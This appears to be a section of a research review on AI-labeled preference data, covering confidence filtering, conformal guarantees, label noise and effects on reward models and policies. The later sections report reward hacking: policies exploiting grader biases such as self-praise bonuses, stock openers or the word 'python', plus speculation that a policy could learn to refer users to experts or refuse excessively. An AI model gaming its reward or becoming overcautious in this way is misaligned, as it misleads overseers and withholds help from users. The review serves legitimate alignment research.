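A stricter threshold usually makes the remaining labels more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of pairs that remain. In an invented example, a labeler compares 1,000 pairs. It matches the human majority on 95% of the 400 pairs where the probability it gives its choice is at least 0.9, on 80% of the 300 between 0.7 and 0.9, and on 60% of the other 300. People are closely split on 20, 60 and 170 pairs in those groups, respectively.

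| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the kept labels | Wrong labels kept | Kept pairs on which people are closely split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 200 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 89% | 80 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 95% | 20 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes 60 wrong labels and 240 right ones. Having people label the 300 least certain pairs would keep those pairs, but it would cost about $200 at Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices. Labeling all 1,000 pairs by machine in both orders would cost about $60.

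Filtering by confidence improves accuracy only if the labeler is right more often when it is confident. If it were right 80% of the time at every confidence level, any threshold would discard data without improving accuracy.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested whether keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.85 would give 85% agreement with people. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and the conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The filter kept 95% of the pairs but reached 85% agreement in only one of 1,000 random splits of the data, because the judge was overconfident.

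Their own method sets the confidence threshold using 500 pairs with human labels. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating how high the true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be, allowing for the small sample. It stops before that figure passes the developer's limit. The resulting threshold keeps disagreement within the limit in at least 90% of calibrations. A cheap model judges each pair first, and if its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

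GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. With a target of 85%, the cascade judged only 60.9% of the pairs and agreed with people on 85.2% of those. If GPT-4 alone would have done about as well on the pairs the cascade judged, it would have agreed with people on roughly two-thirds of the rest, so most of the discarded verdicts were probably correct.

Conformal methods use human-labeled cases to measure how far a judge's answers tend to be from people's. They then replace each of the judge's answers with a set of answers large enough to include the human one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. A set with only one answer can be used as a verdict, while a set with every possible answer amounts to abstaining.

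The guarantee can cover errors among all pairs or only among those the judge decides. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) sends a pair to a person when the prediction set contains both responses, and doesn't count that as an error. A 10% limit on errors counted this way applies to all pairs, so if the judge decides only half of them, up to 20% of its verdicts could be wrong. A developer filtering training data needs a limit on errors among the kept pairs.

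*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits the error rate among the judge verdicts it keeps. It averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the two responses and measures uncertainty by the entropy of the average. For a 10% limit, it picks the loosest entropy threshold at which the kept calibration pairs include at least nine correct verdicts for every wrong one, plus ten more correct verdicts to allow for sampling error.

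| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B: errors on all pairs | Qwen2.5 7B: share kept at a 10% limit | Llama 3.1 70B: errors on all pairs | Llama 3.1 70B: share kept at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 13.4% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

The error rate among the kept pairs was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all six cases. On MT-Bench the two judges made almost the same number of errors overall, but Llama kept more than twice as many pairs because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. With a 5% error limit, Qwen kept only 1.8% of the MT-Bench pairs and Llama kept 7.2%. Badshah and colleagues had removed pairs that people called ties, so the judges would probably keep a smaller share of a set with more close pairs.

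These guarantees assume that the calibration pairs resemble the pairs the judge will see later. When the principle is vague, they also cover only agreement with the annotators' reading of it.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, applied conformal sets to judges that scored summaries from 1 to 5. The sets contained about three scores on average for relevance and almost all five for fluency. They suggest trusting a judge when the set has at most two scores and considering human review when it has five. But their method adds the same margin on both sides of every score, so with a margin of 2, a score of 3 always produces a set of five and a score of 1 always produces a set of three, however sure the judge was. Set width correlated 0.58 with the judge's error across all criteria pooled, but only between −0.01 and 0.34 within a single criterion. The sets are therefore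 better at showing which criteria a judge handles badly than at identifying individual bad verdicts.

### What happens to the trained model

Several teams have trained models on filtered or weighted preference data, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labeled pairs without a separate reward model.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used labelers with at most 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human choices to score one response at a time. The labelers read no written principle, and because they score responses separately, they can't have position bias. Their labels matched human choices on only 63–69% of pairs. The researchers trained larger models on either the most confident labels or all the labels weighted by 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the labeler's probability for its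 choice, so a label at 0.5 has a weight of 0 and one at 0.9 has a weight of 0.8.

| Training data | How often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's |
|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 68.5% |
| Most confident 40% | 67.5% |
| All pairs, weighted by confidence | 72.3% |

These are averages over six combinations of model and dataset. Weighting did best in all six, but one combination accounts for about half of its average lead over the 30% filter, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. In their earlier comparison, training on the most confident labels worked better than training on all the labels without weighting.

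The soft-label loss shows what weighting and dropping leave out. It splits into two parts:

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*) = (2*p* − 1)(−log *q*) + (1 − *p*)[−log *q* − log(1 − *q*)].

The first part is the weighted hard label that Afzali and colleagues used. The second part is smallest when *q* is one half, so it pulls the two responses' scores together. A soft label therefore also teaches the model that the two responses in a close pair should score similarly. Weighting a hard label loses that information, and dropping the pair loses the preference as well. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) trains a model on judges' feedback and keeps every weight at or above 0.1, so uncertain feedback still has some effect.

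Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, some labeled by humans and some by AI. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for some of the methods. The committee consisted of six publicly available reward models.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | UltraFeedback (AI labels) | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
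|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop the pair if GPT-4o disagrees with its label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Drop it if most of the committee disagrees | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label if most of the committee disagrees | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Drop it only if the whole committee disagrees | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Dropping disputed pairs by majority vote helped on all four datasets, though only slightly on the one with AI labels. The rule in the last row drops only pairs that the majority rule also drops, yet on PKU-SafeRLHF it halved the score while the majority rule raised it by a third. This suggests that chance differences between training runs, or the scoring model's quirks, affect these results about as much as some of the cleaning methods do.

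An agreement threshold can be too strict as well as too loose. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) sampled seven chains of reasoning per example and trained only on examples where enough of them agreed. Requiring five matching answers worked better than requiring six, which left too little data, while requiring only three made the model worse.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, filter verdicts during reinforcement learning. The policy writes several responses to a question, a judge compares every pair, and the method looks for cycles in the verdicts. It then finds a ranking of the responses that fits most of the verdicts and discards those that contradict it. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 48.4 with ordinary pairwise rewards and 52.9 with the filter. It scored 52.0 with Elo ratings,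 which smooth out contradictions without discarding verdicts, so most of the gain may come from combining verdicts across the whole group of responses.

### Confident and wrong

A filter can't remove an error that the labeler makes confidently. The invented pairs below show what happens if a developer keeps only pairs with a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Pair | Probability of choosing response 1 when it comes first | When it comes second | Filter on repeats in the first order | Filter on the average of both orders |
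|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 is clearly better | 0.97 | 0.93 | Keeps | Keeps |
| Position decides the verdict | 0.95 | 0.05 | Keeps | Drops (0.50) |
| The road-trip pair | 0.70 | 0.50 | Drops | Drops (0.60) |
| The principle is open, but the labeler always reads it one way | 0.96 | 0.96 | Keeps | Keeps |

Repeating the prompt in one order makes the second pair look almost as safe as the first. A filter that checks only whether these repeats agree would therefore keep nearly all the order-dependent verdicts that Norman and colleagues found in Qwen 3 8B. Stronger models can also be biased by order. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second response more than 60% of the time, while people chose each position equally often.

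The cycle filter can also miss consistent errors. If the judge always sees the responses in the same order and always picks the earlier one, its verdicts form a ranking with no cycles. Liu and colleagues accept that such errors remain, because their method targets random ones.

Judging each pair in both orders can correct much of the bias from response order. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a judge only on pairs that it judged correctly in both orders. In Badshah and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, Qwen2.5 14B was more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one 70% of the time with one order, and 78% of the time with its confidence averaged over both. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure rose only from 74.1% to 74.4%.

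No order check can catch the last pair in the table. Comparing several models might catch it if they read the principle differently, but models often share errors, as Kohli's panel did. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) learn a weight for each pair by checking whether the trained model's preference survives translating the user's message into Chinese and back. They report larger gains over ordinary DPO when they had randomly reversed more of the labels. But they reword the user's message, not a principle, and random reversals are much easier to detect than a consistent misreading.

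### The pairs that filtering removes

Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each of a sample of Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of voters chose the more popular response on pairs that the system judged, and 81.5% did on pairs where it abstained. Random voting would give 69–75% with that many voters, so people had some shared preference on many of the abstained pairs too. The filter therefore removed both pairs with no clear answer and pairs with a recognisable one. Similarly, Weng and colleagues found that rewording flips verdicts even on clear records.

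Dropping a near-tie does little harm if the principle favours neither response. But if the developer drops pairs on which the principle has two reasonable readings, like the road-trip pair, the reward model learns about caution only from obvious cases, such as whether to drive with failing brakes. It might learn that more caution is always better, and it will still have to score checklists and referrals to mechanics. This follows from what the data would leave out, but no experiment here tested it.

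A single threshold also changes the balance between principles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipeline uses a precise principle and a vague one equally often, and the filter keeps 90% of the labels under the precise one and 20% under the vague one. The vague principle's share of the training data then falls from 50% to 18%. An overall error rate of 10% could also hide a rate of 6% under the precise principle and 28% under the vague one. Setting a separate threshold for each principle would reduce both problems, but it requires human labels for each principle.

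Developers can also deliberately keep difficult pairs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) balances pairs whose scores differ by one point on a five-point scale with pairs that differ by two or more. It then drops any pair on which a second judge reverses the preference, which probably removes more close pairs than clear ones.

### Treating unstable pairs as pointers

Clifford and colleagues argue that unstable cases can show where a principle or its priority over others is unclear, so developers shouldn't dismiss them as ordinary noise. They suggest flagging these cases so that people can revise the principles before training.

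In the road-trip case, a developer would collect the unstable pairs under the caution principle and look for a recurring question, such as whether a careful checklist counts as caution. The developer would then add a sentence answering it and relabel the pairs. The developer could still drop pairs on which the principle favours neither response. This takes more human work than a filter, but one new sentence can settle many pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) also directs human effort to difficult cases, using a reward model to find pairs that a language model probably mislabeled, but people correct the labels and don't change the instructions.

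The evidence that revision works is limited. Clifford and colleagues discarded the weakest principles and had a model rewrite those that were only moderately good at predicting human choices, after showing it pairs on which each principle had succeeded and failed. Afterwards, reading the whole list at once and taking a majority vote over separate principles led to the same choice on 78.4% of pairs, up from 73.4%, with a margin of about four points on each figure. The majority vote also matched human choices more often (64.6%, up from 60.7%), but agreement between models hardly rose. The researchers chose which principles to rewrite by accuracy, not instability, so the experiment doesn't directly test their own proposal. They also didn't train a model on the revised labels.

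## Training experiments: what inconsistent labels do to reward models and policies

Filtering never removes every inconsistent label, so some reach the reward model. Random errors in these labels mostly weaken what the model learns, while errors that correlate with a feature of the response, such as its length, train it to reward that feature.

The experiments below trained models, so they are more direct evidence than the judge studies. But the researchers usually injected the errors themselves, and many experiments used a grader, a program or model that marks one response at a time, instead of a preference labeler.

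### Random flips shrink the gaps between scores

As in the loss given earlier, a reward model ties the chance *P* that response 1 wins to the gap between the two scores:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = log[*P* / (1 − *P*)].

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 2.20 means that response 1 wins 90% of the time.

Suppose something reverses each label with probability *e*, whatever the pair. Response 1 then gets the winning label if it won and the label survived, or if it lost and the label flipped:

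*P*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *P*)*e* = (1 − 2*e*)*P* + *e*.

The table shows the result when *e* is 0.2.

| True chance of winning | True score gap | Chance of winning in the labels | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

If a labeler flips each preference with probability *e*, the better response still wins more often as long as *e* is below one half, but every preference looks weaker, and strong ones shrink the most. When *e* is 0.2, the learned reward gap between two responses cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however bad the losing response is.

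Flipping labels also means that no single set of scores fits them all. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time before flipping, the score gaps learned from those two comparisons after flipping add up to 2.09, but direct comparisons of A with C imply a gap of only 1.34. The reward model learns a gap somewhere in between.

Flips also increase the number of labels needed to detect a preference on close pairs, by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the flip rate. This factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

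A labeler that gives different labels to the same near-tie isn't flipping labels in this sense, because its sampled labels still average out to its true preference. Harmful flips are unrelated to how close the two responses are in quality, as when the labeler's chain of reasoning goes wrong on an easy case.

A developer who knows *e* can undo the shrinkage, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 gives back 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that builds this correction into the loss:

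[(1 − *e*) *L*(winner, loser) − *e* *L*(loser, winner)] / (1 − 2*e*),

where *L*(winner, loser) is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and *L*(loser, winner) is the loss for the reversed one. The correction works on average, but dividing by 1 − 2*e* also magnifies chance errors, and the formula assumes that every pair has the same flip rate.

### Errors that follow a feature

Now suppose the labeler adds *b* to the log-odds of any response with a certain feature, such as being long. If *f* is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 otherwise, the log-odds of response 1 winning become

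(*s*₁ + *b f*₁) − (*s*₂ + *b f*₂).

This is still a difference between two scores, so the reward model can fit the biased labels perfectly by giving every long response a bonus of *b*. More labels only make its estimate of the bonus more precise. Unlike random flips, this bias can reverse the order of two responses. If people prefer a short answer to a long one 62% of the time (a score gap of 0.5) and *b* is 1, the labeler prefers the long one 62% of the time.

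Position bias behaves differently because a reward model scores each response alone, without information about the order in which the labeler saw them. Suppose a labeler picks the first response regardless of content on 20% of calls and judges the content on the rest. If the developer randomises the order, those 20% of labels become random, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 10%, and a true preference of 90% appears as 82%. But if the first response always came from the stronger of two models, all the position-driven labels would favour that model, and the reward model would learn to reward its style.

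*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this result. A labeler may make more mistakes when the first response is better than when the second is. For a model that uses only the difference between two scores, these two error rates are equivalent to a single rate, because swapping the pair turns one kind of mistake into the other. If the responses are in random order, error rates of 5% and 25% act like one rate of 15%. Pipelines that sample both responses from the same model, as Bai and colleagues' did, get this protection with almost no extra work, because it is arbitrary which sample comes first.

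Randomising the order of the responses can't remove an effect of the principle's wording. If "is more careful" adds 0.42 to the log-odds that the labeler prefers a checklist, every label made with that phrase has the same shift, and the reward model learns a checklist bonus of 0.42. Drawing each label's principle at random from a list of 16 reduces an effect specific to one phrase to about a sixteenth of its size on close pairs, but it doesn't remove an effect that all 16 share. This dilution may be one reason Bai and colleagues found that varying the principles made their reward model more robust, though they didn't test that explanation.

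### Injected errors in preference labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated the choices of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, corrupted between 5% and 50% of them, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter policy on the resulting labels. They then measured how often the trained policy's response beat the starting model's when summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies.

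When less than 30% of labels were wrong, making another ten percentage points of them wrong lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but not with 50%. The formula for random flips predicts this pattern. Its factor 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the fraction of wrong labels, falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, when wrong labels go from 10% to 20%, but falls from 0.2 to zero when they go from 40% to 50%.

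Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: flipping labels uniformly at random, flipping the labels of close pairs more often, and adding random errors to the reward model's scores. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate, and the researchers conclude that the rate matters, not the type. But none of the three linked errors to a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a biased labeler.

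Their noise rates also count some harmless uncertainty as noise. One setting of the second kind of noise draws labels with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so a reward model could learn the correct reward gaps from them. Judging from nearby settings, about 21% of those labels would still count as wrong for summaries and 29% for dialogue.

Dropping pairs with confidence below 0.8, which removed more than half the data, improved the policy when errors depended on the scores, but not when labels were flipped uniformly at random. However, Gao and colleagues calculated confidence from the reward model that defined the correct answers, and a developer wouldn't have that model. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far training can move the policy or how closely it fits the data, generally didn't help.

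Later work has tested larger datasets and more kinds of error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from their noise-free versions. It found the same scaling trend as without noise, with a slightly looser fit. *PORT* (2026) groups methods for noise-robust preference training into those that soften labels, those that filter pairs and those that reweight pairs.

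*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) is unusual because it tests not only random label flips but also flips that tend to favor shorter responses. Its method, which gives less weight to pairs that look fragile during training, beat other noise-robust methods under both kinds of flips on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The test measured how accurately the trained model chose between responses, so it doesn't show whether a policy's own answers became shorter.

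### Errors in the grader

In reinforcement learning with a grader, the policy learns directly from the grader's marks, without preference labels or a separate reward model. If the grader passes a share *a* of wrong answers and fails a share *b* of right ones, the average mark is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*r*, where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training compares answers to the same question, so the constant *a* cancels, leaving *r* multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. This factor equals 1 − 2*e* when both error rates are *e*. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors mainly slow learning as long as the factor is positive.

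Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random marking errors affected Qwen3 8B as it learned to write short Python programs. They sometimes reversed all the marks for a group of answers to one problem. With 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached with correct marks. It fell by about two points at 30% and substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since a loss of nearly three points at 20% would also fit the data.

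Errors in individual answers did more damage than errors that reversed whole groups. Reversing 10% of answers individually cut the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, while reversing 10% of groups cut it to 89.1. Reversing 10% of groups leaves the other 90% intact, but with eight answers per group, reversing 10% of answers individually would put at least one error in 57% of groups. Preference labels probably resemble the individual errors more, because a labeler judges each pair in a separate call.

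*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders and finds that results vary widely. In one study, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.0% on mathematics problems after training with the marks reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct marks, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the reassuring results may not apply to other model families.

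*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses at 20–30% noise and no safe threshold. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error, since the wrong reference answers in that study came from the model's own mistakes and so weren't random.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of grader error by training two models on arithmetic with a grader that was correct except for one chosen fault. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

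| Fault in the grader | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails right answers that use a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The policies avoided the format that the grader wrongly failed, so that fault did little harm. The last two faults did serious harm, and how much depended on what the policy wrote with the rewarded word. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of mostly correct reasoning, while a policy rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, so training reinforced wrong answers.

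The grader's initial error rate didn't predict how good the policy would be after training. A grader that accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse policy. In preference training, each wrong label rewards the worse response and penalizes the better one.

### How a policy finds what its grader gets wrong

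A policy can't easily exploit grading errors that vary randomly from call to call. If a grader accepts a wrong answer half the time, that answer earns half marks on average, while a right answer earns full marks. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded exploits of the "python" fault only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost normally.

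A reward model removes much of this protection. It gives the same response the same score every time, so chance patterns in the labels become consistent preferences. Suppose a stock phrase has no effect on quality and appears in one response of each of *n* training pairs. Chance alone will typically give it a bonus or penalty of about 2/√*n* in log-odds, which is 0.4 for 25 pairs and 0.04 for 2,500. Training reinforces whichever of the policy's phrasings score well, so the policy will tend to pick up rare phrases that received a bonus by chance. Random label flips make this worse, because they shrink the score differences that reflect quality but not the accidental bonuses.

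Vague principles should make it even worse. If a principle doesn't favour either response, only incidental features separate their scores, and the policy can raise its score only by changing those features. This follows from the arithmetic. No experiment described here has tested it with a vague principle, but several have shown policies exploiting graders that apply written criteria.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. They built a grader with a known bias by adding 0.5 to the score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They then trained Qwen3 4B on instruction following and health questions.

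The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings the policy rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance, so it had little opportunity to discover the bonus.

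The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. This is a problem for a principle about caution, because good cautious answers often refer the user to an expert. If a labeler overvalued referrals, the policy would easily learn to exploit that bias. But a fixed bonus of 0.5 is probably a cruder bias than most real labelers have.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used real model graders with no injected bias. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, and a grader marked each response against a list of written criteria. At regular intervals, they identified the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and measured what share of them a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

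| Grader during training | Wrongly credited share, medical | Wrongly credited share, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The medical policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The pattern was the same for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each configuration only once, but the rise is too large and regular to be chance variation in one run.

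The graders' most common errors were the kind that loose wording encourages. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a response that covered the right topic without making the required statement. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

A stronger grader didn't fix incomplete criteria. About 90% of the weight in the medical criteria went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After training with the stronger grader, judges who saw the criteria preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges who didn't see them preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

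Other cases involve simpler features, such as length and opening phrases. *QUBRIC* (2026) changed only the judge that supplied the rewards. With a Claude Sonnet judge, which favoured longer responses, more of the trained model's answers reached the maximum length. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs because its judge accepted such openers.

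A developer can check whether a policy is learning to please its own grader by having a second, stronger judge from another company score the policy's responses during training, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). A widening gap between the two judges' scores suggests that this is happening, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

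The correction for random flips needs only the flip rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies the same idea to graders, using a small set of checked examples to estimate how often a grader passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right, so it can't remove a grader's preference for long answers or certain phrases.

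Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, drop that assumption. Their method needs a large set of pairs with AI labels and a smaller set that people have also labeled. The corrected DPO loss is

loss on all AI-labeled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on the pairs that have both).

The bracketed term estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. In a hypothetical example, an AI labeler prefers the longer response in 68% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 pairs that people also judged, the labeler prefers the longer response in 70% and people prefer it in 56%. The estimated bias is 14 percentage points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 54%.

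If the AI labeler and the human labelers disagree on 20% of the 500 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, only slightly better than the 2.2 points from human labels alone. The correction removes the bias, but the AI labels add much precision only when they usually match the human ones. If the two sets of responses came from different models, the method also reweights the human-labeled pairs to resemble the AI-labeled ones.

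The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how often its responses beat reference responses. For the first two columns of results, they made the "AI" labels by randomly flipping 40% of the original labels, then restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. For the last column, Qwen3 1.7B labeled the pairs and a larger Qwen model replaced human labelers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

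| Training labels | Summaries, random flips | Dialogue, random flips | Dialogue, weak AI labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds of label, uncorrected | 65.0% | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| Both kinds, corrected | 78.8% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| Only high-quality labels | 80.4% | 68.0% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap to high-quality labels when the errors were random flips, but only about 60% when a weak labeler made them. The weak-labeler result is more relevant to real pipelines, but the larger Qwen model both supplied the "human" labels and judged the final responses.

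Xia and colleagues also give a second method, which estimates the chance that one response beats another without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Their analysis shows that using a single AI verdict per pair adds variance, and that averaging several verdicts reduces it. For a vague principle, either method would move the policy towards the human annotators' interpretation, even though the correct interpretation is an open question.

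### From a vague principle to a trained policy

None of these studies measures how unstable labels from a vague principle affect the trained policy. Clifford and colleagues measured the instability but did not train an assistant, and Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one but did not measure how consistent its labels were.

Kundu and colleagues compared general and specific principles in 2023. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on a single general principle detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human feedback. A vague principle can therefore produce a reasonable policy, but the comparison doesn't show whether a different labeler or wording would have produced the same one.

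*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to act consistently with the rules they state. A rule such as "be safe" could mean refusing almost everything, and the paper notes that a single judge's prior assumptions can decide which reading is used. When several models acted as a jury, their probabilities varied too little to provide a useful training signal, which the researchers attribute partly to the jurors being small models. They ended up asking for specific criteria for refusing instead of open-ended principles.

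*CoPE* (2025) makes a related argument about models trained to label content under written policies. If a policy only bans "offensive content about protected groups", a model can get its training labels right by learning what people generally find offensive, without learning to follow the text. The model has to use the text when the policy defines its terms. Similarly, a reward model trained under a vague principle might learn the labeler's general tastes. For the road-trip question, it might learn to score referrals to a mechanic highly, and a policy trained on those scores might then send users to experts whenever it could.

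A direct test would label the same response pairs under two wordings of one vague principle, train a reward model and a policy on each set of labels, and compare the policies' answers. It would also need at least two training runs per wording, because policies trained on identical labels can differ by chance.
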